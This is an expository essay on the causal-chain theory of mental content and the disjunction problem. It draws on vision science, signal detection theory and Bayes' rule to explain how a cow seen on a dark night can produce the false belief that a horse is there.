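# The causal-chain account of mental content and its explanation of false belief

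## The causal answer to how a brain state can be about something

The causal-chain account of mental content is a theory in the philosophy of mind that aims to explain how a brain state can be about something outside the brain. It holds that a thought is about horses because horses cause such thoughts through a physical chain that includes light, eyes and nerves. Dennis Stampe, Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor developed the modern form of the theory in the late 1970s and the 1980s, much of it at the University of Wisconsin, and philosophers have argued ever since over whether it can account for mistakes. In the standard test case, which comes from Fodor, someone looks across a field at a cow on a dark night and believes that a horse is standing there. Although a cow caused the belief, its content is that a horse is there, which is false.

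### A relation to something that need not be there

The content of a thought, belief or perception is how it represents the world as being, and so what would make it true or false. The belief in the field has the content that there is a horse ahead. Philosophers use the word "intentionality" for being about something (an intention to act is only one instance of it). Franz Brentano brought the term into modern philosophy. In a 1911 passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, he observed that an ordinary relation requires both of its terms to exist. If one thing is larger than another, or causes it, both exist. But when someone thinks of a thing that does not exist, only the thinker has to exist. A reader can love Anna Karenina, for example, even though she is fictional. Brentano came to doubt whether thinking of something is a relation in the proper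 sense, and suggested calling it "quasi-relational".

In 1874 Brentano also claimed that no physical phenomenon has anything like this feature. Many have taken him to mean, further, that aboutness has no physical explanation. Crane, in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, warns that analytic philosophers have often misread Brentano, but the puzzle does not depend on what Brentano meant.

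The question of how a brain state can be about something is hardest for physicalism, the view that everything is physical, including minds, or at least that the physical facts fix everything else. Papineau, in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, asks how the belief that Lima is the capital of Peru, if it is an arrangement of neurons, can be about a city the believer has never seen. Neurons have weight, voltage and position, and they stand in physical relations to other things, such as being two metres from the door. None of these seems to be the same as being about the door, and a voltage is neither true nor false.

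According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, the orthodox approach among analytic philosophers of the late twentieth century was to look for a theory that states in other terms the conditions under which a state has its content. This meant neither denying that beliefs have aboutness nor accepting it as a basic feature of the world with no further explanation, though a physicalist could do either. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, quotes Fodor's slogan for the project: "If aboutness is real, it must really be something else."

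Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, states the naturalistic constraint as a schema: "R represents S" is true if and only if some condition C holds, where the statement of C contains no words for meaning, aboutness or intention. Saying that a thought is about horses because it refers to horses breaks this constraint, since "refers" is one of the words that need explaining.

The sign % means percent, and a red octagon by the road means stop, because people have agreed to use them that way. Their meaning is derived, because it comes from the minds of the people who use them. Thoughts about percentages do not seem to depend on any such agreement. If every representation got its meaning from someone's interpretation of it, the interpreter's own thoughts would need another interpreter, and so on without end. So some states must have original meaning, which they do not get from anything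 else that has meaning. The causal account tries to explain where original meaning comes from.

### Meaning that cannot be false

One kind of meaning fits easily into the physical world. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, called it natural meaning, as when spots mean measles or the recent budget means a hard year. One can't say that the spots meant measles but the patient didn't have measles. With non-natural meaning, what is meant can be false. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor has made a mistake and it isn't.

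Smoke means fire in the way that spots mean measles. If there was no fire, the smoke did not mean fire, and a forest ranger who concluded that it did was mistaken. But when a bus conductor rings a bell to signal that the bus is full, the bell means that even if the bus has empty seats. Beliefs can also be false, but they have no conductor who intends something by them. A theory of mental content therefore has to explain how meaning that can be false arises from physical relations like the one between smoke and fire, which cannot be false.

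Grice criticized causal theories of non-natural meaning. C. L. Stevenson had proposed that a sign means something if it tends to produce an attitude in an audience and if the same attitude in speakers tends to produce the sign. Grice replied that men who expect to spend the evening dancing tend to dress in tails, and that onlookers who see the tails tend to expect a dance, but that wearing tails does not mean "I am going to a dance". His objection concerns communication between people, so it doesn't carry over directly to the states of one brain, but it does show that something can have regular causes and effects without having non-natural meaning.

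### Why likeness fails and causes do better

The older physical explanation was resemblance. Locke and Hume held that ideas refer to things by being images of them, impressed on the mind through the senses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the main objection, that an image resembles too many things, back to Ockham in the Middle Ages. A picture of a man walking up a hill is also a picture of a man walking backwards down it. A picture of Gandhi resembles all his lookalikes, but a thought about Gandhi is not about them. Fodor adds that resemblance is symmetric, so if it were enough for representation, a horse would represent the thought of it.

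Stampe's 1977 paper, which started the modern discussion, used the complaint about likeness to argue for a causal account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* retells Stampe's example of a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. Likeness cannot be what makes it a photograph of Judy, because it looks just as much like Trudy, and if it is a bad photograph it may look like neither. It is a photograph of Judy because she stood in front of the camera and the light that formed the image came from her.

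Unlike resemblance, causation runs in one direction and can single out an individual. Two tigers can be as similar as you like, but only one of them left this set of prints. Causation also meets the naturalistic constraint if anything does, since, in Fodor's words, to wonder about its place in nature "is to wonder whether there *is* a natural order".

A defender of likeness might appeal to descriptions instead, but descriptions can't explain how thoughts as a whole come to be about the world. Probably only one person was the Indian nationalist leader assassinated on 30 January 1948, so a thinker who has that description in mind is thinking of Gandhi and not of a lookalike. That description, however, only connects the thought of Gandhi to other concepts, such as "leader" and "assassinated", whose content also needs explaining.

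### From the horse to the token

A mental representation is an inner state, such as a pattern of neural activity, that has content. A token is one occurrence of it, and to token a representation is to have it occur. Suppose that in good daylight a horse stands in a field and an onlooker's brain tokens the representation "horse". The chain between the animal and the token has these links:

1. The horse. Sunlight strikes the coat, which absorbs some wavelengths and reflects others.
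2. The reflected light. It leaves the animal in all directions, with a pattern of intensity and wavelength that depends on the coat, on the shape and posture of the body, and on the light that fell on it. Only the sliver that enters the pupil goes any further.
3. The retinal image. The cornea and lens bend that light into a small, upside-down image at the back of the eye. A solid animal has become a flat pattern, and its far side has left no trace in it.
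4. The receptor response. Pigment molecules in the receptor cells absorb the light and change shape, which changes the voltage across the cell's membrane. The light itself goes no further than this; what passes on is electrical and chemical.
5. The optic nerve. Other cells in the retina combine and compare the output of many receptors, and the last of them, the ganglion cells, send trains of electrical impulses along their fibres. Those fibres make up the nerve.
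6. The visual cortex. The impulses arrive by way of a relay deep in the brain, and cells in the cortex respond to edges at particular angles, to movement, and further along to larger shapes.
7. Stored knowledge. Earlier encounters with horses have altered the connections between cells, so that a pattern of this sort now tends to set off one response and not another. The horse in the field sends nothing new at this point. What enters here comes from the onlooker's past.
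8. The token. The representation "horse" occurs, and the onlooker believes that there is a horse ahead.

Energy passes from link to link along this chain, and the state of each link depends on the one before. If the horse had stood differently, the light would have differed, and so would the image, the voltages and the impulses. Nothing horse-like travels down the chain, and no small picture of a horse arrives at the end. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a summary of his 1981 book, describes the dependence between links as information. A receptor's discharge carries the information that a photon has arrived, and the pattern across a cluster of ganglion cells carries the information that there is a sharp edge in the light.

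Information in this sense passes along a chain by what Dretske calls the xerox principle. If C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A, just as a copy of a copy still reproduces the original. For example, a sound carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, so the sound also carries the information that someone is pressing the button. The principle explains how a state deep in the brain can carry information about a horse fifty metres away. But the state also carries information about every intermediate link, including the light on the retina. The problem of explaining why the belief is about the horse and not the light is called the distality problem.

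The last two links, experience and belief, differ in how much detail they carry. Dretske compares sensory experience to a photograph, which holds the horse's colour, size, posture and surroundings together. The belief that there is a horse discards nearly all of this and keeps only the information that a horse is there. A grey pony at the far hedge and a chestnut mare by the gate produce very different experiences but the same token. Dretske thinks that recognition consists in discarding detail in this way, and that someone who learns what a horse is learns to do this. A person can see a duck in dim light and get information about it without taking this last step, and so without believing that it is a duck.

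### Two ways of stating the theory, and no room for error in either

The simplest way to turn the chain into a theory of content is what Fodor calls the crude causal theory. In the wording Cummins gives in *Covariance II*, a token of a symbol denotes whatever caused it, and the symbol as a type expresses the property whose instances reliably cause its tokens. "Horse" means horse because horses reliably cause "horse". Cummins also quotes a stricter version from Fodor's 1987 book *Psychosemantics*, on which it must be a natural law that all and only instances of the property cause the symbol.

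Cummins explains why the theory needs the "all", even though most horses never cause anything in a given person's head. If a person's "horse" tokens have only ever come from brown horses, or from one horse called Dobbin, the theorist must explain why "horse" doesn't mean brown horse, or Dobbin. The theorist has to say that any horse would cause the token if it had a fair chance, and then define a fair chance without mentioning attention, inference or knowledge, all of which have content.

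The "only" condition is a bigger problem, because it rules out mistakes. In the dark field example, a cow causes a "horse" token, which should be an error if "horse" means horse. But on this theory the meaning of "horse" depends on what causes it, and cows on dark nights are among its causes. "Horse" therefore means something like horse-or-cow-on-a-dark-night, and the belief is true because the field contains one. Fodor named this the disjunction problem. Excluding cows as too unreliable a cause doesn't solve it. Cummins points out that a sufficiently detailed description of the circumstances will make the connection reliable, and that some errors are reliable anyway, as when someone takes every shrew for a mouse.

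Fodor has a more general argument that the trouble lies in the idea of causation itself. Suppose a state of affairs S is the truth condition of a representation R because S caused R. Merely possible things cause nothing, so S must be actual. But if R's truth condition is actual, R is true. On this account, then, a representation has a truth condition only when that condition is met. Fodor said only that nobody at Wisconsin had found a way round the argument, not that it was decisive. He still thought that a causal account of some kind was the best hope available.

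Dretske's 1981 theory starts from probability instead. A signal r carries the information that s is F when two things hold:

P(s is F, given r and k) = 1

P(s is F, given k alone) < 1

Here s is the source, F is a condition it may be in, and k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities there. The second line requires the signal to make a difference. The definition needs k because the same signal can carry more information to someone who knows more. If you already know that your opponent's knight is on one of two chess squares, a signal that it is not on the first also carries the information that it is on the second. The probabilities must also reflect a law-governed dependence. A thermometer in one room carries no information about the room next door, even if the two happen to be equally warm, because its reading would not change if only the other room cooled.

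Dretske requires a probability of exactly 1, partly because a lower threshold would let information be lost along a chain even when every link passed it on. If .9 were enough, each of two links could pass at .91 while the chain as a whole fell below .9. If the links fail independently, the probability is about .83 for two links and about .52 for the seven steps from horse to token. A lower threshold would also allow a signal to carry the information that something is F, and the information that it is G, but not the information that it is both. Finally, information would no longer be enough for knowledge, since nobody knows that a ball is red merely because it came from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones.

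Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thinks that demanding a probability of 1 is a mistake, though not one that defeats the general plan. The obvious worry is that nothing in nature is that reliable. Dretske replies that every measurement takes some conditions as fixed. The spring in a voltmeter could weaken, but nobody counts that possibility when asking what a sound voltmeter indicates. Nobody counts the chance that a normal adult is hallucinating an entire football game, either. Dretske calls these fixed circumstances channel conditions and concedes that where they stop is partly a pragmatic matter. This concession is significant for a theory that aims to rest on physical facts alone. Dretske answers that our ordinary notion of knowledge is loose in the same way, which seems fair as far as knowledge goes.

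Under this definition, no token can carry false information. If r occurs, and the probability that s is F given r is 1, then s is F. Dretske accepts this result, saying that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. In the field example, if cows on dark nights can produce "horse", then the probability of a horse given that token is below 1, so the token does not carry the information that there is a horse. At most it carries the information that there is either a horse or a cow in bad light, which is true. Making daylight a channel condition would save the link between "horse" and horses. But a token produced on a dark night would then fall outside that condition, and under the definition it would lack information rather than have false content.

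Dretske knew this, and distinguished what a belief means from the information its tokens happen to carry. The job of blue ink on a map is to carry the information that there is water, so a blue patch means water even where the map-maker put it on dry land by mistake. Dretske proposed that learning gives brain states a similar job without a map-maker. A child who has learned "bird" from birds and then applies it to an airplane has a false belief. Whether learning can determine a brain state's job is a separate dispute, which the definition of information does not settle.

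### What speaks for the causal answer

Many philosophers have preferred to repair the causal theory rather than drop it, even though a theory with no place for mistakes may look unpromising.

If two mares are as alike as Judy and Trudy, and someone looks at one of them and thinks that she is lame, the thought is about the mare whose light entered the thinker's eye. No amount of detail in the thinker's picture of her could settle which mare the thought is about, and it is hard to name anything other than the causal route that does. Likewise, the mistaken belief on the dark night is about the particular cow that caused it, even though it is wrong about that cow. So even in a case of error, the causal view explains half of the belief, namely which animal it is about. The other half is how "horse" can stand for horses when a cow produced it, which the photograph of Judy doesn't help explain.

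The best-known argument concerns substances. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, imagines Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is not H2O but a substance with a long chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. At ordinary temperatures and pressures, nobody can tell it from water, and in 1750 nobody on either planet knows enough chemistry to discover the difference. Oscar on Earth and his counterpart on Twin Earth may be exact duplicates in appearance, feelings and inner monologue, but Oscar's word "water" applies to H2O and his counterpart's to XYZ. Putnam concludes that "'meanings' just ain't in the *head*". The example became famous through a longer paper, Putnam (1975), *The meaning of 'meaning'*, and others have extended the conclusion from words to beliefs. A causal theory predicts this conclusion because the two men's internal states are the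 same but are causally connected to different liquids.

The same reasoning covers ignorance and error about a subject. Many people think tomatoes are vegetables. On the causal view, they are still thinking of tomatoes, because tomatoes are what they have been dealing with, but they are wrong about one fact. If a thought were instead about whatever fitted the thinker's description, these people would not be thinking of tomatoes at all, which is hard to believe.

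Twin Earth makes a strong case that surroundings help to fix content, but it does not show that causes are enough. Putnam argued for a claim about which things a word applies to, and some of the cases don't run through the speaker's own senses. He could not tell an elm from a beech, but held that "elm" still meant elms when he used it because other people could tell them apart. Papineau adds that involving something outside the head is not special. Being married and being solvent also involve outside things, and they aren't about anything. Nor can the cause be all that distinguishes one thought from another. The ancient Greeks had two concepts of Venus, one for the evening star and one for the morning star, even though the same planet caused both.

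Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, compares the senses to measuring instruments, which goes further towards explaining how causes might make a brain state be about something. When the alcohol in a thermometer stands at 3.5 centimetres, that fact carries the information that the air is at 10°C, because the height of the column depends on the temperature. Hearing may similarly measure loudness and pitch, and sight the position and extent of things. Even recognising a tuba could be a measurement of this kind, on a scale marked "tuba", "trumpet" and "violin" instead of degrees. The comparison also allows for error. If some alcohol leaks out through a small hole in the glass, the column may stand at the 10° mark when the air is at 12°, and it is natural to call that reading wrong.

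It is natural partly because people built the thermometer and know what it is for, so its meaning may be derived from them after all. But Dretske found that the physical relation is itself selective, in a way that does not come from any user. Suppose that every sphere in some region happens, by accident, to be plastic. A brain state can depend on an object's being a sphere without depending on its being plastic, and so carry only the first piece of information. Beliefs are selective in the same way, since one can believe that a thing is a sphere and have no opinion about what it is made of. The likeness is limited, because where a law ties two properties together, no signal can carry information about one without the other, while a person can easily believe that a thing has one without believing that it has the other. Still, even a voltmeter has a little of the intentionality that Brentano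 thought only minds had, and Dretske held that people differ from voltmeters in how they process and use the information they receive.

If some further condition can make "horse" mean horse even when a cow triggers it, the causal chain can explain how the cow does so. The senses, like the leaking thermometer, lose and distort part of the incoming signal. The brain then adds to it from its own earlier states, and the result can be a "horse" token when there is no horse in the field.

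## How limits of the senses produce error

A healthy eye, with no fault like the hole in the thermometer, can send the brain the same signals from a cow as from a horse. This can happen because receptors respond identically to things that differ, or because random events disturb the signal. Distance, darkness or a hedge can also keep the light that would have revealed the difference from reaching the eye.

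### Different things, same response

In good light, human vision depends on three types of receptor cells called cones. *The Interplay between Neurotransmitters and Calcium Dynamics in Retinal Synapses* labels them S, M and L, for the short, middle and long wavelengths to which they are most sensitive. A cone's response depends only on how much light it absorbs, so a weak light at a wavelength it absorbs well can have the same effect as a strong light at a wavelength it absorbs badly. A full description of a light might list its intensity at 31 wavelengths, one every 10 nanometres from 400 to 700. The cones reduce those 31 numbers to three, and many different lights produce the same three.

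Yellow is the standard example. The figures below are simplified and omit the S cones, which hardly respond to any of these lights.

| Light | L response | M response |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units at 580 nm (yellow) | 90 | 60 |
| 60 units at 540 nm (green) | 54 | 60 |
| 120 units at 640 nm (red) | 36 | 0 |
| The green and red lights together | 90 | 60 |

The mixture contains no light at 580 nm, but it has the same effect on the cones as pure yellow light, so nothing further along the chain can distinguish the two. Phone screens produce yellow this way. (Whether either light is really yellow depends on whether colours exist outside the perceiver, which is a separate dispute.) Colour matches can also lead to plainly false beliefs. A tailor might pick a thread that matches a coat under the shop's lamp and conclude that the two have the same dye, then find that they look different in daylight.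 The belief was already false in the shop, where the coat and the thread had the same effect on the tailor's cones.

Solid objects produce a similar ambiguity, because the image on the retina is flat. The image's height equals the object's height divided by its distance and multiplied by the depth of the eye behind its optical centre. *Alignment conditions of the human eye for few-photon vision experiments* (van der Reep and Löffler, 2025) uses a model eye with a depth of 16.9 millimetres for its simulations. In that eye, a cow 1.4 metres tall at 70 metres, a horse 1.6 metres tall at 80 metres and a plywood cut-out of the right size would all cast images about a third of a millimetre high. Using a second eye or moving a few steps to one side would remove some of the ambiguity, though at 70 metres the views from the two eyes hardly differ.

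### Noise in the light and in the receptors

Even when two things produce different responses on average, a single glance may not distinguish them, because light arrives at random in separate packets of energy called photons. If a receptor absorbs an average of N photons in the period over which it sums them, the actual count varies with a standard deviation of √N. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore N/√N, or √N, which falls as the light dims. According to *Colour vision in nocturnal insects*, night can be up to 100 billion times dimmer than sunshine.

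Suppose a pale patch on an animal's coat supplies a receptor with 10,000 photons on average and a darker patch beside it supplies 8,000. The difference of 2,000 is twenty times the random variation in the brighter patch's count, which is about 100. In light a hundred times dimmer, the counts average 100 and 80, and the difference is only twice the variation. If the light dims another hundredfold, the averages are 1 and 0.8, and the variation is five times the difference. A single count from each patch is then nearly useless for telling which is paler. As *Night skies through animals' eyes* points out, a more sensitive detector can't remove this uncertainty, because it comes from the light itself. The eye can reduce it only by collecting more photons, over a larger area or a longer time.

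The receptors add noise of their own. In dim light, vision depends on rods, which contain a pigment called rhodopsin. A rhodopsin molecule changes shape when it absorbs a photon, but occasionally heat alone has the same effect. Bocchero and Pahlberg (2023), in *Origin of Discrete and Continuous Dark Noise in Rod Photoreceptors*, recorded from 10 mouse rods in complete darkness and counted 68 such events in 5,052 seconds, or about one every 74 seconds. In 11 rods with half the normal amount of rhodopsin, they counted 39 events in 5,965 seconds. This is about half the rate, which is good evidence that the events come from the rhodopsin itself.

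*The discovery of the ability of rod photoreceptors* (Pugh, 2018) gives a rate of 0.006 false events per second for each primate rod, or about one every three minutes. At that rate, a patch of 10,000 rods would produce about 60 false events every second. Each one has the same size and time course as the response to a real photon. The disjunction problem therefore already appears inside a single receptor, because the same kind of electrical event can be caused by a photon or by something that involves no light.

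### Distance, darkness and hedges

Poor viewing conditions make both problems worse. At 700 metres, the cow's image on the retina is a tenth as tall as at 70 metres and covers a hundredth of the area, which means far fewer receptors respond to it.

Cones contribute little to vision in the dark, because a cone must absorb hundreds of photons to respond. Vision then depends mostly on the rods, which are all of one type. They provide one measurement of a light instead of three, so differences in colour no longer register as colour. The fovea, the central spot of the retina, has no rods, so an onlooker who looks straight at the cow puts the middle of its image on the part of the eye that works worst in the dark.

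Rods elsewhere on the retina pool their signals. Kilpeläinen, Westö and colleagues (2024), in *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding*, estimate that about 6,880 rods feed each ganglion cell of the kind they studied in macaques. Pooling gathers enough photons to produce a usable signal, but it blurs any detail smaller than the pool, probably including a cow's horns at 70 metres.

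More simply, a hedge may hide the animal's head and legs, so that the onlooker's eye receives light only from a back and a flank that could belong to either animal. The onlooker could identify the animal by the light from the horns, but the leaves block it.

### An alarm that is usually wrong

Signal detection theory describes how well a detector can do when different causes can produce the same response. For example, a rabbit's brain might set off an alarm in response to certain shapes and movements, some of which come from foxes but most of which come from harmless things such as deer and blowing branches.

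1. Each encounter produces a response of some strength in the rabbit's brain. Because of noise and varying conditions, the responses to harmless things form a bell curve, and so do the responses to predators. The predator curve has a higher average, but the two overlap. For simplicity, suppose that both have a standard deviation of 1 and that the harmless curve has an average of 0.
2. The sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Here d' = 1.5, so the predator curve has an average of 1.5.
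3. The criterion is the strength above which the alarm fires. Suppose it lies midway between the averages, at 0.75.
4. The criterion is 0.75 below the predator average, and 77% of a bell curve lies above that point. So the alarm fires for 77% of predators, which are hits, and stays silent for the other 23%, which are misses.
5. The criterion is 0.75 above the harmless average, and 23% of a bell curve lies above that point. So the alarm also fires for 23% of harmless things, which are false alarms.

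How often an alarm is correct depends on both these rates and how common predators are. If 5% of encounters are with predators, 1,000 encounters turn out roughly as follows.

| | Predator | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 39 | 215 | 254 |
| No alarm | 11 | 735 | 746 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Predators trigger only 39 of the 254 alarms, about 15%. A given predator is much more likely to trigger the alarm than a given harmless thing, but harmless things are 19 times as common.

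The alarm can still be worth having. It raises the chance that a predator is there from 5% to 15%, and silence lowers it to 1.5%. Suppose the rabbit loses one unit of energy each time it flees and 20 each time it fails to flee from a predator. Over 1,000 encounters, a rabbit that never fled would lose 50 × 20 = 1,000 units, and so would a rabbit that fled every time. A rabbit that followed the alarm would flee 254 times and miss 11 predators, losing a little under 500 units.

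With these costs, no other criterion would do better. The general rule is to fire whenever the response is more than β times as likely to come from a predator as from a harmless thing, where

β = (odds that a thing is harmless) × (cost of a needless flight) / (saving from a justified flight).

Here β = 19 × 1/19 = 1, so the best criterion is midway between the averages of the two curves, where they are equally high. If a missed predator meant a loss of 100 units, β would be 19 × 1/99, or about 0.19, and the best criterion would drop to −0.35. The alarm would then fire for 97% of predators and 64% of harmless things, and only about 7% of alarms would be correct. The rabbit would be wrong more often than with the midway criterion, but it would be better off because it would miss fewer predators.

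The penalties for the rabbit's errors are invented, but Pugh describes an experiment on mice in which false alarms were the worse mistake. The mice ran on a wheel, often for hundreds of turns between trials, and got water if they left it promptly after a dim flash. Leaving at the wrong moment wasted all that running. One mouse left on only 1% of trials without a flash, and it responded to only 8% of flashes that delivered about a dozen photons to the eye. It behaved as if it had a high criterion, as the theory predicts when false alarms carry a heavy penalty.

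Poor conditions reduce sensitivity (d'). If dusk lowered the rabbit's d' from 1.5 to 0.5, a midway criterion would give 60% hits and 40% false alarms. Moving the criterion cannot make up for this loss, because lowering it produces more false alarms and raising it produces more misses. The criterion may also shift with what the perceiver expects, causing further errors.

### The fewest photons a person can see

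In 1942 Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne measured how little light a person can detect. Their observers let their eyes adapt to the dark, watched for brief blue-green flashes away from the centre of gaze, and reported whether they had seen each one. The light needed to see a flash 60% of the time ranged from 54 to 148 photons at the surface of the eye. About 4% of that light is reflected, the eye absorbs half of the rest before it reaches the retina, and at least 80% of what reaches the retina passes through unabsorbed. The rods therefore absorbed at most 5 to 14 photons. Since the flash covered about 500 rods, the same rod would rarely have absorbed two photons, so a single rod must be able to respond to a single photon.

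They checked this estimate with a statistical argument that needs no assumptions about losses in the eye. If a person sees a flash whenever the rods absorb at least n photons, how quickly the chance of seeing rises with brightness depends on n. This is because photons arrive at random, so equally bright flashes sometimes supply at least n and sometimes don't. If n were 1, a flash seen 50% of the time would be seen 29% of the time at half the brightness and 75% of the time at double. If n were 6, a flash that supplied 6 photons on average would be seen 55% of the time, 8% of the time at half the brightness and 98% of the time at double. The observers' answers fitted values of n from 5 to 8, in reasonable agreement with the direct measurement.

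Hecht, Shlaer and Pirenne (1942) concluded that variation from trial to trial at the threshold comes mainly from the light, not the observer. Pugh explains that later work, starting with Horace Barlow in 1956, gave noise in the retina a larger role. On this view, the observers in 1942 had adopted high criteria to avoid reporting flashes they hadn't seen. Teich, Prucnal and colleagues (1982), in *Multiplication noise in the human visual system at threshold*, ran similar tests but in some blocks encouraged people to report a flash whenever there might have been one. Such methods showed that people can detect flashes with a third of the energy or less, though they also give more false alarms. Estimates of the human threshold range from one rod absorbing one photon to about a dozen rods doing so, and *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold* attributes this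 spread to biases of this kind.

To reduce this bias, experimenters can ask when a flash occurred instead of whether it did. Vanderleek (2025) explains in *One photon in a sea of darkness* that someone who sincerely denies seeing any of twenty dim flashes may still identify reliably when they came. Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016) used this method in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, with a source that produces photons in pairs. A camera detected one photon while the other went towards the eye, so the experimenters could pick out the trials on which they had sent just one. Three men in their twenties heard two tones 0.8 seconds apart, chose the one that had come with the light, and rated their confidence.

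Of 30,767 trials, 2,420 qualified as single-photon trials. The men chose correctly on 51.6% of these, against 50% for guessing (P = 0.0545). Adding results from a weak laser lowered the P value to 0.014. On the 242 trials in which they were most confident, they were right 60% of the time (P = 0.001).

An effect this small could be real. The photon reached the eye on only about 20% of the selected trials, and the eye registers about 30% of the photons that reach it. A signal arose in about 6% of trials, so even an observer who noticed every signal and guessed on the other trials would have scored only 53%. But the main result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and no single subject's results were significant.

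Kilpeläinen and colleagues dispute the finding. They compared two tasks: detecting a flash in darkness, and telling which of two flashes is brighter. If the brain had access to the signal from every photon, detection should be easier, because random variation grows with the number of photons. If the retina discards signals below some minimum, comparing flashes can be easier, because the dimmer flash brings the signal up to the minimum and all the extra light in the brighter flash adds to the signal that gets through. All five observers were better at comparing flashes. The responses of 54 macaque ganglion cells that fire when light increases showed the same pattern, but those of 11 cells that respond to decreases did not.

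In the model that best fitted the human results, the retina passes on a signal only when at least two photon-like events coincide in a pool of about 2,000 rods, and the brain applies a further threshold. A lone photon then goes unseen, but so do most of the false events that heat produces in the rods. In this model, the retina's wiring sets part of the criterion, and an observer can't relax that part by trying harder.

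The group also reports an unpublished near-repeat of the single-photon experiment, with more trials, in which people did no better than chance. If that result holds up, it would weigh heavily against the 2016 finding. Van der Reep and Löffler treat the question as open, and their group in Leiden was preparing its own test in June 2025. They also note that experimenters have aimed their flashes at angles from 7° to 23° away from the centre of gaze without agreeing on the best one. Tinsley and colleagues used 23°, on the side of the retina nearer the nose. Older measurements found the greatest sensitivity between about 10° and 15°, but on the side nearer the temple, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Poor aim would make a real ability harder to detect, so it can't explain a positive result.

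### What makes the cow a false alarm

On a dark night, few photons from the cow reach the onlooker's eye, and they arrive irregularly. The rods also sometimes signal when no light has hit them, and the retina pools signals from too many rods to preserve details such as the horns. A horse could have produced the same pattern. If the features that usually distinguish horses are strong enough in the pattern, it meets the criterion for "horse", and the brain tokens "horse". This causal route from a cow to a "horse" token can be described in physical terms, without mentioning meaning or aboutness.

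Calling the result an error assumes that the token means horse. Signal detection theory makes the same kind of assumption when it sorts responses into hits and false alarms. This is harmless in the laboratory, because the experimenters have told people what to report and know what they showed them. No such instructions determine what the rabbit's alarm or the onlooker's "horse" token means. If the token meant "horse or cow in bad light", every probability would stay the same, but the response to the cow would count as a hit.

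It doesn't help either to say that the token means whatever causes it in good conditions. Ryder points out that recognizing a tuba may take good light, while recognizing stars takes darkness. Which conditions count as good seems to depend on what the state represents, and that is what a theory of content has to explain.

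## How earlier states of the brain produce error

Two people with equally good eyes can stand at the same gate on a dark night, receive the same faint pattern of light from the same cow, and form different beliefs. One, who keeps horses in the field, believes a horse is there, while the other, who runs a dairy, believes a cow is there. The difference must come from the state their brains were in before the light arrived.

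Experience can leave such differences without any reasoning. In *The origins of concepts*, Weiskopf (2008) describes people learning to recall an arbitrary string of letters, such as XOL, whenever they see another, such as WEV, so that one representation tends to cause the other. Similarly, single neurons tend to strengthen their connections when they fire together. Practice can also make a complicated shape stand out from similar shapes that an untrained viewer can't tell apart. In the horse-keeper's brain, the sight of this field has probably become linked to "horse", so a vague outline is enough to set off the token.

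### Bayes' rule and the cow at night

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the best way to combine an earlier state with new evidence. The prior is the probability that a perceiver's brain in effect gives to a state of the world before the present sensory evidence. ("In effect" because nobody supposes that the onlooker does sums at the gate.) If the animal must be either a horse or a cow, the rule is:

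P(horse, given evidence) = P(evidence, given horse) × P(horse) / [P(evidence, given horse) × P(horse) + P(evidence, given cow) × P(cow)]

Suppose nine in ten of the animals in this field have been horses, so the horse-keeper's prior for a horse is 0.9. A dim outline like tonight's has a probability of 0.6 given a horse and 0.4 given a cow. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a horse given the outline is (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.54/0.58, or 93%, so the horse-keeper judges the animal to be a horse. With an even prior, the probability would have been only 60%.

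By day, the cow's horns and udder are visible. Such features have a probability of 0.01 given a horse and 0.9 given a cow, so the posterior probability of a horse falls to 0.009/0.099, or 9%. The table also includes the dairy farmer, whose prior for a horse is 0.1.

| Onlooker | Prior for horse | Verdict for horse at night | Verdict for horse by day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse-keeper | 90% | 93% | 9% |
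| Dairy farmer | 10% | 14% | 0.1% |

In daylight both onlookers correctly believe that the animal is a cow. At night the evidence is too weak to make them agree, so what each believes depends on their history. The features visible in daylight favour a cow by 90 to 1, so someone whose prior for a horse was above about 99% would still believe the animal was a horse, even while looking at its horns.

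The horse-keeper can be wrong without any malfunction. Out of 1,000 animals on such nights, 900 would be horses and 100 cows, and this outline would come from 540 of the horses and 40 of the cows. She would say "horse" 580 times and be wrong 40 times, or 7% of the time, and no other response to this outline would be right more often. If the owner then sold most of the horses, so that only one animal in ten was a horse, the outline would come from 60 horses and 360 cows. Until her prior reflected the change, she would still say "horse" and be wrong 86% of the time.

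The prior helps set the criterion here, as the odds that a thing is harmless did for the rabbit's alarm. If both mistakes are equally bad, the horse-keeper's brain should token "horse" unless the evidence favours a cow by more than 9 to 1.

### A prior for slow speeds

Some priors seem to affect perception regardless of what the perceiver believes. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, used one to explain several mistakes people make about movement. When a small patch of the eye's image contains only a straight edge, the patch shows how fast the edge is moving at right angles to itself, but not whether it is also sliding along its length. Many velocities therefore fit the same measurement, and sensory noise adds to the uncertainty. Their model assumes that slow speeds are more common than fast ones, combines this prior with the measurements by Bayes'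 rule, and picks the most probable velocity.

For a pattern of stripes moving at right angles to its length, their equation reduces to

perceived speed = true speed × C² / (C² + k)

where C is the contrast between the stripes and k is a constant that grows with the noise and with the strength of the preference for slow speeds. If k were 0.01, stripes at 50% contrast would appear to move at 96% of their true speed, and stripes at 10% contrast at only half of it. People do see faint stripes as slower, and the same effect may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog.

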